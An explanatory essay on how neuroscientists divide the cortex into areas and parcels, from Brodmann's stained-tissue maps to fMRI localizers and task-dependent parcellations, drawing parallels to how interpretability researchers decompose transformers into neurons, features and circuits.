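# Dividing brains and neural networks into units: what the disputes over brain maps teach interpretability

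## What does it mean to divide a brain or a neural network into units?

Neuroscientists divide the brain into parts to study it, and researchers do the same to explain artificial neural networks. In both fields, a unit is a part that an explanation treats as one thing. A unit can be a patch of brain tissue, a single nerve cell, or a pattern of activity that appears in a language model whenever the text is in French. In *Challenges and future directions for representations of functional brain organization*, Bijsterbosch, Harrison and colleagues similarly define a "brain unit" as any spatially defined neural entity that researchers can treat as a basic functional processing unit. This definition leaves open how large a unit should be and what determines its boundaries. Neuroscientists have argued about both questions for more than a century, and neural network researchers have begun to do so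 too.

### The cortex and its areas

The cerebral cortex is the outer layer of the brain. Conway and Loggia (2026), in *The cortical canvas*, compare it to the rind of an orange, which could be peeled off as a sheet, and say it holds the cell bodies of the neurons responsible for perception, long-term memory and decision-making. In the rhesus monkey the sheet is about 2 millimetres thick, according to *Proteomic features of gray matter layers and superficial white matter* (2024). By convention, anatomists count six layers in most of the cortex, stacked from the surface inwards, which differ in their mix of nerve cells, supporting cells, fibres and blood vessels.

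The layers of the cortex look different from place to place. To see the differences, an anatomist cuts a postmortem brain into thin slices and stains them, for example with a dye that colours the cell bodies and leaves the rest pale. Under a microscope, the anatomist can then see the size, density and layering of the cells, which anatomists call cytoarchitecture. They may draw a border where the pattern changes abruptly.

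A cortical area is a patch of cortex that researchers consider different from its neighbours. In *A Multi-modal Parcellation of Human Cerebral Cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues list four properties that can differ: the fine structure of the tissue, including its cells; its function; its connections with other areas; and its internal layout, such as the orderly map of the visual field within each visual area. The definition does not guarantee that all four change at the same boundary. Estimates of the number of areas in each half of the brain have ranged from about 50 to about 200.

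Stained tissue comes from dead brains, so it cannot show activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in living people, though indirectly. When the neurons in a region become more active, its blood supply rises by more than the cells need. This lowers the share of haemoglobin without oxygen, which changes the local magnetic properties that the scanner detects, as *Research progress and clinical application of functional magnetic resonance imaging* explains. The scanner records a series of values over time for each voxel, a small cube of tissue. Bijsterbosch and colleagues put the number of voxels in an adult's grey matter at about 100,000 when each cube is 2 millimetres on a side. Constable (2026), in *Structure–function relationships across scales*, notes that a cube of this size can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons.

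Researchers use the scanner in two ways. In task fMRI, a person does something, such as listening to a story, and the researchers compare the signal with a baseline. In resting-state fMRI, the person lies in the scanner with no task, and the researchers look at how the signal rises and falls spontaneously. If the signals in two places correlate over time, those places have high functional connectivity, whether or not a nerve fibre runs directly between them.

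In neuroscience, a parcellation is a division of the brain, or of the cortex alone, into regions that do not overlap. Glasser and colleagues give several reasons for wanting one. It gives laboratories shared names for areas, so they can compare their results. It also reduces the number of variables. With 100,000 voxels, there are about five billion pairs whose connectivity could be studied, but with Glasser and colleagues' map, which has 180 areas in each hemisphere, there are 64,620. Finally, it offers a foundation for explaining how the cortex works. A map must meet a much higher standard for this last purpose than for the other two, because even an arbitrary grid would supply shared names and reduce the data if everyone agreed to use it.

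### The transformer and its parts

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The calculation uses weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its intermediate results are called activations, and they differ with every input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned weights as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

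Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a regular structure. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this model. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at each position in the text becomes a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

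Every layer has two halves. The first contains attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, takes an average with those weights of information from all of them, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer. The second half of the layer works on each position separately and contains the model neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. A model neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, and the word "model" keeps it apart from a nerve cell. If x is the vector in the stream at one position, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, model neuron i computes

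aᵢ = σ(vᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and adds aᵢ times a fixed vector wᵢ to the stream. Here vᵢ, bᵢ and wᵢ are weights, aᵢ is the neuron's activation, and σ is a simple curve that keeps the result near zero for most negative inputs. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 small has ready-made parts with clear boundaries, including 144 attention heads and 36,864 model neurons. Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless call dividing a network into these parts the naive approach. Two other kinds of unit have become common. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, which researchers often take to be a direction in its activations, that is, a fixed pattern across many coordinates. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe,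 2024) gives the example of a model that receives the sequence ABABA and predicts B. Certain attention heads pick out an earlier A, and other heads work with them to attend to the token that came after it. This well-known mechanism covers only part of the path from input to output, since it leaves out how the model detects the repeating pattern.

The choice of units affects all the work that follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, often use what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering: they decompose the network, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test the hypotheses. When a test fails, the hypothesis about a component may be wrong, or it may have been a mistake to treat that part of the network as a component at all, and researchers cannot tell which from the failure alone.

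### Useful units and real boundaries

Someone who proposes a division may be claiming only that it helps people predict, compare or intervene. Or they may be claiming that it follows boundaries that exist in the system whether or not anyone draws them. Philosophers call a boundary bona fide if it exists independently of human perception, as the surface of an apple does, and fiat if it depends on a human decision (Vogt, Grobe and colleagues, 2012, *Fiat or Bona Fide Boundary*). The Equator is a fiat boundary, and on the traditional account so is the line between a thumb and the rest of the hand.

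A fiat boundary can be very useful. All of fMRI depends on voxels, for example, even though the scanner's settings, not the tissue, determine their edges. Constable argues that a voxel is itself a parcel, only a smaller one, so working with voxels does not avoid the problem of maps, as some colleagues hope it will.

Different maps can also be about equally useful. Researchers build statistical models that predict a person's behaviour from the connectivity between regions, and Constable reports that for maps of roughly 200 to 400 regions, the choice of map makes little difference to the results. This is partly because many such models add up a large number of connections into a single score, which loses the detail. If maps with different borders predict about equally well, good prediction is weak evidence that any one of them has its borders in the right place.

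Vogt and colleagues argue that the distinction between real and decided boundaries depends on scale and perspective. For example, a cloud has a crisp edge when seen from the ground, but up close it is a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually. A part of an organism may also have no physical gap around it and still be a natural unit from the perspective of function, development or evolutionary history. Vogt and colleagues wrote about organisms, but their argument also seems to apply to software, in reverse. The boundary between two model neurons is sharp because each has its own weights, but it may mean little for function if the network spreads each property it represents over many neurons.

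*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) takes the stronger position that what counts as a part of the brain depends on the behaviour being explained. If that is right, no single parcellation could serve every purpose, and the boundaries of the relevant parts may change with the behaviour being studied. Once researchers have chosen a behaviour to explain, evidence can still show that a proposed boundary is in the wrong place, so the boundaries are not arbitrary.

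Nobody knows the brain's true functional organisation, and Bijsterbosch and colleagues trace much of the disagreement in resting-state research to this. They attribute the rest to differing goals. Some researchers want units that match the biology, while others give priority to predictions that would help in the clinic.

### Partitions and overlapping decompositions

In a partition, each place belongs to exactly one unit. A parcellation is a partition. In an overlapping decomposition, one place can belong to several units, to different degrees. In a table of weights with a row for each place and a column for each unit, a partition has a single 1 in each row and zeros everywhere else, while an overlapping decomposition can have several nonzero weights in a row. Bijsterbosch and colleagues call the two forms hard and soft parcellation, though the second stretches the usual sense of "parcellation".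 They note that soft units often consist of several separate pieces spread through the brain. Both forms can describe the same cortex. According to *Parcellating cerebral cortex*, each cortical area may take part in multiple, partially overlapping networks, so the areas can form a partition while the networks they make up overlap.

In an artificial network, each coordinate of a layer belongs to exactly one model neuron, but features need not divide up the coordinates this way. Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and represents three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first coordinate changes whenever any one of the three features is present, so it doesn't belong to any single feature. Because the directions are not at right angles, the features also interfere with one another. When only the first feature is present, a reading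 along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 when it should give zero. This interference stays tolerable if few features are present at once.

Interpretability researchers call this arrangement superposition. They train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small auxiliary networks, to recover the directions from the activations. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice, and the same doubt applies to brain maps.

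An overlapping decomposition is hard to compare with a partition, so researchers often convert it into one by assigning each location to the unit with the largest weight there. A voxel with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 then looks the same as one with weights of 1 and 0, and the map shows a border where the data change only gradually. This step alone may account for some of the disagreement between two maps.

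### Three kinds of disagreement

Two divisions of the same thing may differ because of measurement error, a difference of scale, or incommensurability. Switzerland can illustrate all three. It has 26 cantons, four national languages, and rivers that flow to the North Sea, the Mediterranean, the Adriatic and the Black Sea.

If two surveys place the border between French and German in the canton of Valais a few villages apart because one of them visited too few households, the disagreement is measurement error. Both surveys measure the same language border, and visiting more households would bring their results together.

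A map of the cantons and a map of the municipalities differ in scale but do not conflict. Although the second has far more lines, every municipality lies inside one canton, so merging the municipalities in the right groups reproduces the cantons.

The map of languages and the map of river basins are a harder case. Almost all of Valais drains into the Rhône, yet its people speak German in the east and French in the west, while the French speakers of Neuchâtel live in the basin of the Rhine. Merging basins cannot produce the language regions, and a better survey would not help. Two divisions are incommensurable when they follow different criteria, cannot be translated unit for unit, and have no agreed standard for choosing between them. A flood engineer needs the basin map and a school inspector needs the language map. If everyone agreed that the map was for flood control, they would have a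 standard for choosing, and the dispute would end even though the two maps still differed. Thomas Kuhn, who made the word "incommensurable" famous in the 1960s, applied it to whole scientific theories whose concepts differ too much for direct comparison. The sense that matters for maps is narrower and concerns only the units and the criteria behind them.

In principle, the three can be told apart. Measurement error should shrink as data improve. When two maps differ only in scale, the smaller areas of one fit inside the larger areas of the other. When the divisions are incommensurable, their borders cross, and better data do not change that. In practice, a single disagreement can involve more than one of the three. Glasser and colleagues divided earlier anatomists' area 31 into three smaller areas, which is a plain difference of scale. They also merged areas 29 and 30 into one complex because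 the finer division did not show in their scans, and they expect that higher-resolution data may split it again. The merger also looks like a difference of scale, but its cause is a limit of measurement.

A researcher with access to an artificial network can read every activation exactly, which removes one source of error. Other sources remain, because the researcher still has to choose which texts to run through the network and which method to apply to the results. Sharkey and colleagues report that the units an SAE finds depend on the data used to train it. This might be a kind of measurement error, with each set of texts giving a partial view of one true set of features, or it might mean that no single set exists.

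## Why did maps drawn from the cells of the cortex disagree?

In the first half of the twentieth century, several anatomists used stained tissue to divide the human cortex into areas. Korbinian Brodmann counted 43 areas, Constantin von Economo and Georg Koskinas counted 107, and Cécile and Oskar Vogt counted about 200. Some of the difference came from what the anatomists stained, and much of it from how small a change they accepted as a border.

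### From a stained section to a border

The Nissl stain, the usual one for mapping the cortex, shows the cell bodies but little of the fibres that connect them. An anatomist follows the cortex through a long series of stained sections and marks each point where the pattern of layers changes. The anatomist then joins the points across sections to draw lines on the surface of the brain, which together enclose an area.

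Brodmann (1909), in *Regional variations in cell structure of the cerebral cortex*, listed what can change at the border between two cortical areas. The cells may become more densely packed, through the whole depth of the cortex or in one layer. They may change in size, or a new type of cell may appear. A layer may thicken while its neighbours thin, or the whole cortex may become thicker or thinner. In extreme cases the number of layers changes, because one splits, disappears or merges with another.

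Some borders are easy to see. Layer IV, the inner granular layer of small cells, splits into three sublayers in area 17, the visual area at the back of the brain. Brodmann noted that this area is recognisable with the naked eye, even in fresh tissue. Another clear border runs along the central sulcus, the groove between the frontal and parietal lobes. Area 3, behind the border, has a distinct layer IV, while area 4, in front of it, lacks layer IV and has giant cells called Betz cells in layer V. Brodmann found the same transition in humans, marmosets, rabbits and wallabies.

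The front edge of area 4, where it meets area 6, is much harder to place. Both areas lack layer IV, so they differ mainly in their Betz cells, which thin out gradually, with isolated ones scattered well in front of the rest. Brodmann called the choice of a line there "purely subjective" and thought only a comparison of many brains could settle it. He also admitted that area 46 is not clearly distinct from its neighbours in cell structure. Yet on his published map, areas 6 and 46 each have their own symbol, just as area 17 does.

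### What each map counted

Brodmann worked in the Vogts' laboratory in Berlin from 1901 to 1909. His map of the human cortex has 43 areas, grouped into 11 larger regions. Other authors give different totals for the same map, partly because its numbers run up to 52. Brodmann used one numbering scheme for all mammals and left out 12 to 16 and 48 to 51 on the human map. Area 49, for example, is a strip of cortex he found in the kinkajou, the flying fox, the rabbit and the hedgehog. The highest number is therefore nine more than the number of areas. He also divided the human insula, a part of the cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, into unnumbered front and back zones, so a count that includes them comes to 45.

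Later authors have added to the confusion by revising Brodmann's map but keeping his name on it. Brodmann placed most of the straight gyrus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe, in area 11. He saw differences that would have justified a separate area, but left area 11 whole for clarity. Prkačin, Petanjek and Banovac (2024), in *A novel approach to cytoarchitectonics*, call part of the same fold "Brodmann area 14r", a label Brodmann never used on a human brain.

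Von Economo and Koskinas published their atlas in Vienna in 1925. They also worked from stained cells, but they named areas with letters, such as F for the frontal lobe, and added more letters for finer distinctions, as in FDm. According to *The Isocortex of Man* (Bailey and von Bonin, 1951), a later study of the human cortex from Chicago, von Economo mostly kept close to Brodmann's areas. Much of the difference between Brodmann's 43 areas and von Economo and Koskinas's 107 therefore comes from how finely each map divided the cortex.

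The Vogts instead used the Weigert stain, which colours myelin, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres, and drew borders where the pattern of fibres changed. Nieuwenhuys and Broere (2023), in *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex*, report that Oskar Vogt found 66 areas in the frontal lobe and 30 in the parietal lobe. Collaborators mapped the rest, and one of them, Lungwitz, divided Brodmann's area 19 alone into 17 areas.

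The Vogts were convinced that cells and fibres always give the same borders, so they attributed the higher count to the many borders Brodmann had overlooked, not to the different stain. Three of their collaborators examined both kinds of section and reported that the borders agreed completely. But all three belonged to the Vogts' school, and if they knew where the fibre borders lay when they looked for the cell borders, their report is weak evidence.

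There was also evidence against the Vogts' view. The anatomist Alfred Campbell, whose map of 1905 preceded Brodmann's, found that the fibre pattern of area 4 extends one or two millimetres further forward than the cell pattern. Brodmann quotes his explanation, which was that Betz cells have long branches that add to the fibres some distance from the cells themselves. If he was right, the two stains can put the edge of the same group of cells in different places without either being wrong.

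Campbell and Brodmann also disagreed about cortex whose cells both had examined. Campbell treated the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's speech area, as cortex without a layer IV. Brodmann replied that the layer is distinct there and that Campbell had missed it. Neither was necessarily wrong, because Bailey and von Bonin found that layer IV thickens steadily from nothing near the central sulcus to 0.3 millimetres at the front of the brain. When a layer thickens gradually, where it begins depends on how much of it an observer requires. Two careful anatomists with different thresholds will draw different borders, even with better sections.

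### Areas as organs

Brodmann also claimed that each cortical area functions as an organ in itself, like the liver or the kidney. The Vogts often repeated this, and according to Bailey and von Bonin, Oskar Vogt added that the boundaries between the organs were "hair-sharp". If areas are organs, their boundaries are real and a large region without borders looks unfinished, whereas an anatomist who treats areas as convenient labels can reasonably stop dividing when the differences become faint.

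Bailey and von Bonin thought their predecessors had gone astray because they expected the cortex to be divided into organs. Anatomists had long recognised a few regions with a distinctive structure, and several of these had turned out to have their own functions. Wide stretches of all four lobes remained undivided, so anatomists who believed in organs looked for them there. Brodmann also expected the brain to become more differentiated as it evolved, and regarded differentiation as a higher perfection, which made it seem natural that the human cortex should have more and more subdivisions.

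The evidence for the organ theory was good for a few areas. Area 17 coincides with the region that receives signals from the eyes, and area 4 with the source of the strongest pathway for movement. Bailey and von Bonin accepted both, but they had two objections to applying the theory everywhere. First, if a difference in structure implies a difference in function, then large regions with nearly the same structure probably do similar things. Second, the function of a piece of cortex depends on its connections as well as its cells. Areas 17 and 4 support the second objection, since they have unusual connections as well as unusual layers, and nobody knew how the layers contributed to their function.

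Oskar Vogt's study of Lenin's brain is an extreme example of inferring function from cells. Vogt found many unusually large cells in layer III, which he believed linked one area with another, and in 1929 he concluded that Lenin had been an "association athlete". Hansson, Fangerau and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneers of modern brain research*, judge that experiments do not sufficiently support this conclusion, but add that Vogt had to be politically cautious in Moscow at the time. They also note that some of Brodmann's areas, including area 19, are not functionally meaningful units.

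### The attack on the maps

In 1946 the psychologist Karl Lashley and his colleague George Clark published a critical examination of such maps, based on the cortex of the spider monkey. They wrote that charts of the cortex were "little more than the whim of the individual student" unless the criteria were clearly stated and objectively verifiable. Without stated criteria, nobody can find out whether a border is in the right place, because a second anatomist who draws a different border has not shown that the first one was mistaken.

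Five years later, Bailey and von Bonin used Lashley and Clark's sentence as the motto of their chapter on the brain map, and supplied much of the detailed evidence for it. They began by pointing out how few brains the famous maps were based on. Campbell had examined three hemispheres completely and two more in part. Von Economo and Koskinas evidently had three brains, and took most of their photographs from a single hemisphere. Brodmann never said precisely what material he had used, and he published a detailed description of the areas only for a monkey. Bailey and von Bonin found it remarkable that physiologists had relied on his human map for decades without seeing the data.

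They also objected to how the maps were drawn. Anyone can see the difference between areas 17 and 18, they wrote, but the difference between 18 and 19 is tenuous and very hard to recognise. A map that gives all three areas equally distinct markings, such as dots, hatching and broken lines, misleads readers because they cannot tell the strong border from the faint one. On their own map, Bailey and von Bonin coloured the cortex by type. Cortex without a layer IV is yellow, ordinary six-layered cortex is pink, and cortex with a thin layer IV is orange, so readers can see the transition between the two.

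Their strongest evidence came from a sorting exercise. They chose more than 300 places on the surface of one hemisphere without first looking at them under the microscope, photographed the cortex at each, pasted the photographs onto cards and shuffled them. They took a distinction seriously only if they could learn to recognise it without knowing where the photograph came from. In large parts of the frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, they found no distinction that passed this test. They could easily describe differences between any two photographs placed side by side, but they could do the same with two photographs taken 0.2 millimetres apart in the same fold.

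They found a similar problem in the written descriptions. Von Economo had separated one parietal area from its neighbour partly because its horizontal layers were more distinct, but two pages earlier he had described the neighbour's layers as more visible. They could not find some of his areas at all. They were struck most by what they called the "astounding homogeneity" of the human cortex. They allowed that finer distinctions could be made, but denied that these served any useful purpose at the time.

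Bailey and von Bonin relied mainly on a single brain, though an exceptionally well-preserved one, so their complaint about small numbers also applies to them. Their card exercise also tested a slightly different skill from mapmaking. An anatomist looking for a border sees both sides of it on one section, with the same staining and angle of cut, whereas someone looking at a single card has to recognise an area without a neighbour for comparison. A person may be able to see that two shades of grey differ when they touch but be unable to name either one alone. The exercise is therefore strong evidence against the idea that each area has a recognisable structure of its own, and weaker evidence that there are no borders between areas.

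Brains also differ from person to person, so two maps based on different brains can disagree even if each is accurate. Bailey and von Bonin describe a study of the inferred frontal gyrus in 18 hemispheres by Kononova, of the Brain Institute in Moscow. The size and extent of the areas varied between brains, and even between the two halves of one brain. The transitional zones were sometimes so wide that they looked like areas themselves. Kononova concluded that no single map of the frontal region could fit every individual.

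The Vogts' maps met with the most scepticism, and most of their results were forgotten. Nieuwenhuys and Broere consider this entirely undeserved. They blame a German technical vocabulary of more than 80 terms and the critics' inexperience with the Weigert stain, which is difficult to use. They have also reconstructed a map of 182 areas from the school's published drawings. They are persuasive about the critics' inexperience, since Bailey and von Bonin admitted that they had little success with fibre stains and so were poorly placed to judge what others saw in them. But this does not show that the borders are reliable. The drawings come from only three brains, and Oskar Vogt's original 66 areas include two that no later student of the frontal lobe could find. Hansson and colleagues add that recent research has not confirmed many of the school's 63 temporal areas, while newer methods find at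 least twice as many areas in the insula as the six the Vogts saw. Recent estimates for the whole cortex are again about 200 areas, but maps with the same total can still divide the cortex differently.

### Replacing the eye with a measurement

Bailey and von Bonin knew that measurements could settle such disputes, but asked, "of what?" They suggested the thickness of the layers and the size and density of the cells, though they found these exasperatingly slow to measure with the equipment of 1951.

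Computers removed that obstacle. Zaborszky (2021), in *Brain Structure and Function*, lists four shortcomings of the classical maps. They lacked observer-independent measurements, left out the cortex inside the folds (two-thirds of the total), showed little of how individuals differ, and were flat. Karl Zilles and his school in Germany set out to correct all four. To address the first, Axel Schleicher, Zilles, Katrin Amunts and others developed a statistical test for the position of a border and published its mature form in 1999.

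The method starts with a digital image of a section stained for cell bodies. A program divides the image into tiny squares and calculates the percentage of each square that stained cell bodies cover. The researchers mark the top of layer II and the bottom of layer VI, and the program draws many closely spaced lines across the cortex between these boundaries. The percentages along each line form a density profile, a curve that peaks in the crowded layers and dips in the sparse ones. The program then stretches all the profiles to the same length so that thick and thin parts of the cortex can be compared.

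Next, the program reduces each profile to ten numbers. Five describe the curve itself: its average height, the depth at which it balances, its spread, its lopsidedness and how peaked it is. The other five describe the steepness of the curve in the same way. The program then takes two neighbouring blocks of profiles, with perhaps 15 in each, and calculates how far apart they are:

D² = (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

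Here m₁ and m₂ are the average profiles of the two blocks, each a list of ten numbers, and S measures how much these numbers vary, and vary together, within the blocks. Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides by this variation, so a difference counts for more when the profiles within each block are alike. Suppose the program used only the average density, which was 20 per cent in one block and 23 per cent in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points within each block. The blocks would then be two standard deviations apart, and D² would be 4.

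The program moves both blocks along the cortex one profile at a time and repeats the calculation. Inside a uniform area, D² stays low. As the line between the blocks approaches a border, D² rises, and peaks when the blocks lie entirely on opposite sides of it. A significance test, corrected for the large number of positions tested, then shows whether the peak is higher than chance would explain. The researchers repeat the procedure with blocks of different sizes and accept a border only if the peak stays in the same place and reappears in neighbouring sections.

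This method largely answers Lashley and Clark's criticism. Its criteria are explicit, and two laboratories that run the same program with the same settings on the same section will get the same peaks, whatever they expected to find. It also compares each piece of cortex with its neighbour, which Bailey and von Bonin's cards did not allow.

Using a program to find borders does not remove the need to choose which property to measure. The percentage of a square that cell bodies cover can be the same for a few large cells as for many small ones, and it does not directly measure fibres. A program that measured myelin could follow the same steps and, as Campbell's observation suggests, find its peak a millimetre or two away. Both results would be objective, but the statistics could not show which one marks the edge of the area.

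The test also detects abrupt changes more readily than gradual ones. If the cortex changes at a steady rate, neighbouring blocks differ by about the same amount everywhere, so D² is raised along the whole stretch but has no clear peak. The test could therefore find no border where layer IV gradually thickens towards the front of the brain, even though the cortex at the two ends looks very different. That may be the right result, but it follows from defining a border as an abrupt change.

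A significance test also doesn't determine how large a difference should count as a border. For two blocks of n profiles each, the test statistic is n/2 times D², so it grows with the number of profiles even if the cortex stays the same. In the earlier example, suppose the two densities differ by only half a point instead of three. The difference is far from significant with 15 profiles in each block, but with 150 it would pass an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level, before any correction for testing many positions. Profiles that lie close together also pass through much of the same tissue, so they are not fully independent, and the test may overstate the evidence.

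Prkačin and colleagues met the same difficulty in a recent study of single cells. They outlined the bodies of 90,723 nerve cells from three frontal areas in five brains and found that average cell size differed significantly between all three areas. The average was 165 square micrometres in area 9 and 177 in area 24, but individual cells within each area varied by about 100 around the average, so a single cell's size is almost no help in telling which of these two areas it came from. The study also could not test where the borders lie, because the researchers first located the areas from earlier maps and descriptions. They report that individual experts still draw most areas and layers this way, relying on experience and the literature.

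Anatomy alone could not show which differences matter, and the Vogts had already looked for other kinds of evidence. Hansson and colleagues describe Oskar Vogt's interest in the neurosurgeon Otfrid Foerster, who operated under local anaesthetic and electrically stimulated the cortex of awake patients. The Vogts could use such stimulation to test their borders physiologically, by checking whether its effects changed where the fibre pattern changed.

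## Does dividing the brain by function give stable borders?

Electrical stimulation can show what a piece of cortex does, but only in surgical patients and only where the surgeon has exposed the brain. Since the 1990s, researchers have used fMRI to map function in healthy volunteers. Some regions appear in nearly everyone, but their exact borders are much less stable and can move with the threshold, the amount of data and the task.

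### Finding a region with a localizer

A functional localizer is a short scan that finds a region by what it responds to. To find the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe, a researcher shows a volunteer pictures of faces and objects. For each voxel, the researcher tests whether the signal is higher for faces. Adjoining voxels that pass a chosen threshold become that person's face area. In a separate experiment, the researcher averages the signal over these voxels to test an idea about what the region does.

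*Divide and conquer* (Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher, 2006) gives an example from research on scenes. Russell Epstein and Nancy Kanwisher found a region that responds more to scenes than to faces or single objects. Some of the scenes were furnished rooms, so the region might have been responding to the many objects in them. In a second experiment, they showed furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the objects rearranged at random. The region responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so the layout of the space seemed to be enough to produce the response.

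Researchers run a localizer on each person because the same coordinates in two brains can fall in different regions. Saxe and colleagues compare a region found this way to the Gulf Stream, whose course shifts so much that sailors have to find it by measuring the water temperature. Even a detailed group map can misplace a person's regions. *Functional localization of visual motion area FST in humans* compared two motion-sensitive regions, found by localizer, with their positions on Glasser and colleagues' map. The median overlap was 43 per cent for one region and 11 per cent for the other, where overlap is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas and 100 per cent is a perfect match.

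The border of a localized region depends on the threshold, because the response often fades gradually. Saxe and colleagues reply that Mount Fuji has no sharp edge either, yet nobody objects to its name. They add that the edges of the face area are impressively sharp, and that blood flow and data processing may blur other borders that are sharp in the tissue. The comparison is a good defence of naming a region, but no reason to trust the exact line around it. If the response peaks at the same point in two scans, but the voxels above the threshold form a circle with a radius of 10 millimetres in one and 7 millimetres in the other, the overlap is only 66 per cent. A longer scan alone can enlarge the circle, because more data make weaker differences significant, as with density profiles in stained tissue.

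Repeated scans give mixed results. Saxe and colleagues cite evidence that the position and selectivity of localized regions are strikingly consistent between sessions. But *Consistency and variability in functional localisers* reports "surprisingly low" consistency within the same person for regions that respond to words and objects, and recommends collecting more data. Both findings could be true if a region's centre stays in place while its edge moves.

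A set of localizers also doesn't produce a parcellation. On the side of the occipital lobe, researchers find one region by comparing responses to bodies and objects, another by comparing responses to moving and stationary images, and a third by comparing responses to objects and textures. A voxel can pass two of these tests or none, so the regions may overlap or leave gaps, and they need not follow the borders of cell-based areas.

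### The dispute over localizers

Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that separate localizer scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of the brain. Saxe and colleagues wrote their paper in reply, and Friston and Henson (2006) answered it in the same issue of the journal with *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*.

The critics' main premise was that a localizer is part of a larger experiment with some of its conditions missing. Suppose people passively view faces and objects in the localizer, then memorise only faces in the main experiment. Because no one has memorised objects, the researcher cannot tell whether a region's preference for faces changes when people use their memory. A factorial design would include all four combinations of picture and task. Friston and Henson argue that without such a design, researchers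 assume that a region's preference is the same in every context.

Saxe and colleagues objected that a factorial design uses the same data to find a region and to measure its preference. Noise that helps a voxel pass the threshold also inflates the measured preference. Friston and Henson called this a misunderstanding. They would use the difference between faces and objects only to find the voxels, then test other effects, such as the effect of memorising, which are statistically independent of that difference in a balanced design. They are right about these other effects, but measuring the strength of the preference for faces still requires separate data.

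The two sides also disagreed about statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Saxe and colleagues claimed that testing a handful of regions gives far more power than testing tens of thousands of voxels. Friston and Henson replied that the gain comes from searching a smaller volume, and that a whole-brain analysis can restrict its search in the same way. They are right, but Saxe and colleagues had a practical reason to worry about whole-brain searches. Of 1,705 articles in one database that reported significance values for brain locations, 49 per cent gave only values uncorrected for the number of places tested.

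On two other points, the sides were closer than their tone suggests. The critics said that studying a single region cannot show that a response is specific to it, because other regions may respond the same way. Saxe and colleagues agreed, and recommended comparing several regions or adding a whole-brain search. The critics also said that an average over a region is unbiased only if all its voxels respond alike. Saxe and colleagues replied that researchers can test this, and that some had. For example, the pattern of activity across the face area distinguished faces from other things, but not bottles from shoes.

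Friston and Henson also worried that localizers hide differences in anatomy. If two people process faces in different places, researchers using a localizer will give both places the same name. They can reduce this risk by accepting only voxels in a particular fold of the brain, as Saxe and colleagues recommend.

Researchers now apply localizers even to language models, and *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* calls localizers increasingly popular. Friston and Henson had suspected that regions defined by localizers would disappear from the field. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* reports that regions selective for faces, places, bodies, text, speech and language appear in roughly the same location in nearly every neurotypical person. This is good evidence that the regions exist, but it doesn't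 show whether their borders stay in place when a person changes task.

### Parcels that move with the task

Salehi and colleagues (2020), in *There is no single functional atlas even for a single individual*, tested whether functional borders stay in place. They used functional connectivity, the correlation between signals, instead of a contrast between two conditions. Their main data came from one man, co-author Constable, whom they scanned 33 times over ten months, and they used 30 of those sessions. Each session included two resting scans and six tasks, such as guessing cards, judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes, and watching film clips. Using a single brain avoided differences in anatomy between people.

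The researchers drew a separate map for every scan, 240 in all. Salehi (2019), in *Individualized and Task-Specific Functional Brain Mapping*, explains the method, which has three steps. It starts by laying a map of 268 parcels, made from other people's scans, over the brain. Next, it picks the most typical voxel in each parcel, called the exemplar. This is the voxel whose signal has the smallest total distance to the other signals in the parcel. After the program scales all signals to the same length, the squared distance between two signals with an average of zero is

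d = 2 − 2r

where r is their correlation, so the exemplar is the voxel that correlates best with the rest on average. Finally, the program discards the old borders and regrows the parcels from their exemplars. At each step, it considers the voxels that touch a growing parcel and adds the one closest to its exemplar, until every voxel belongs to a parcel. The number of parcels stays at 268, so researchers can follow the same parcel from map to map, but parcels cannot merge or split.

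To compare tasks, the researchers randomly split each task's sessions in half and made one map from each half by majority vote. They measured the share of voxels that two maps assigned to the same parcel. Over 1,000 random splits, maps from the same task agreed significantly better than maps from different tasks. The two resting maps were very similar, and the map for film clips differed most from the others.

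Parcel sizes were also enough to identify the task. A program given only these sizes identified the correct condition for new scans 71 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight conditions. In two other datasets, accuracy was 66 per cent for eight people in the Midnight Scan Club, a project that scanned each volunteer on ten days, and 73 per cent for 514 people in the Human Connectome Project. Within a task, parcel sizes predicted how well the man performed in a given session.

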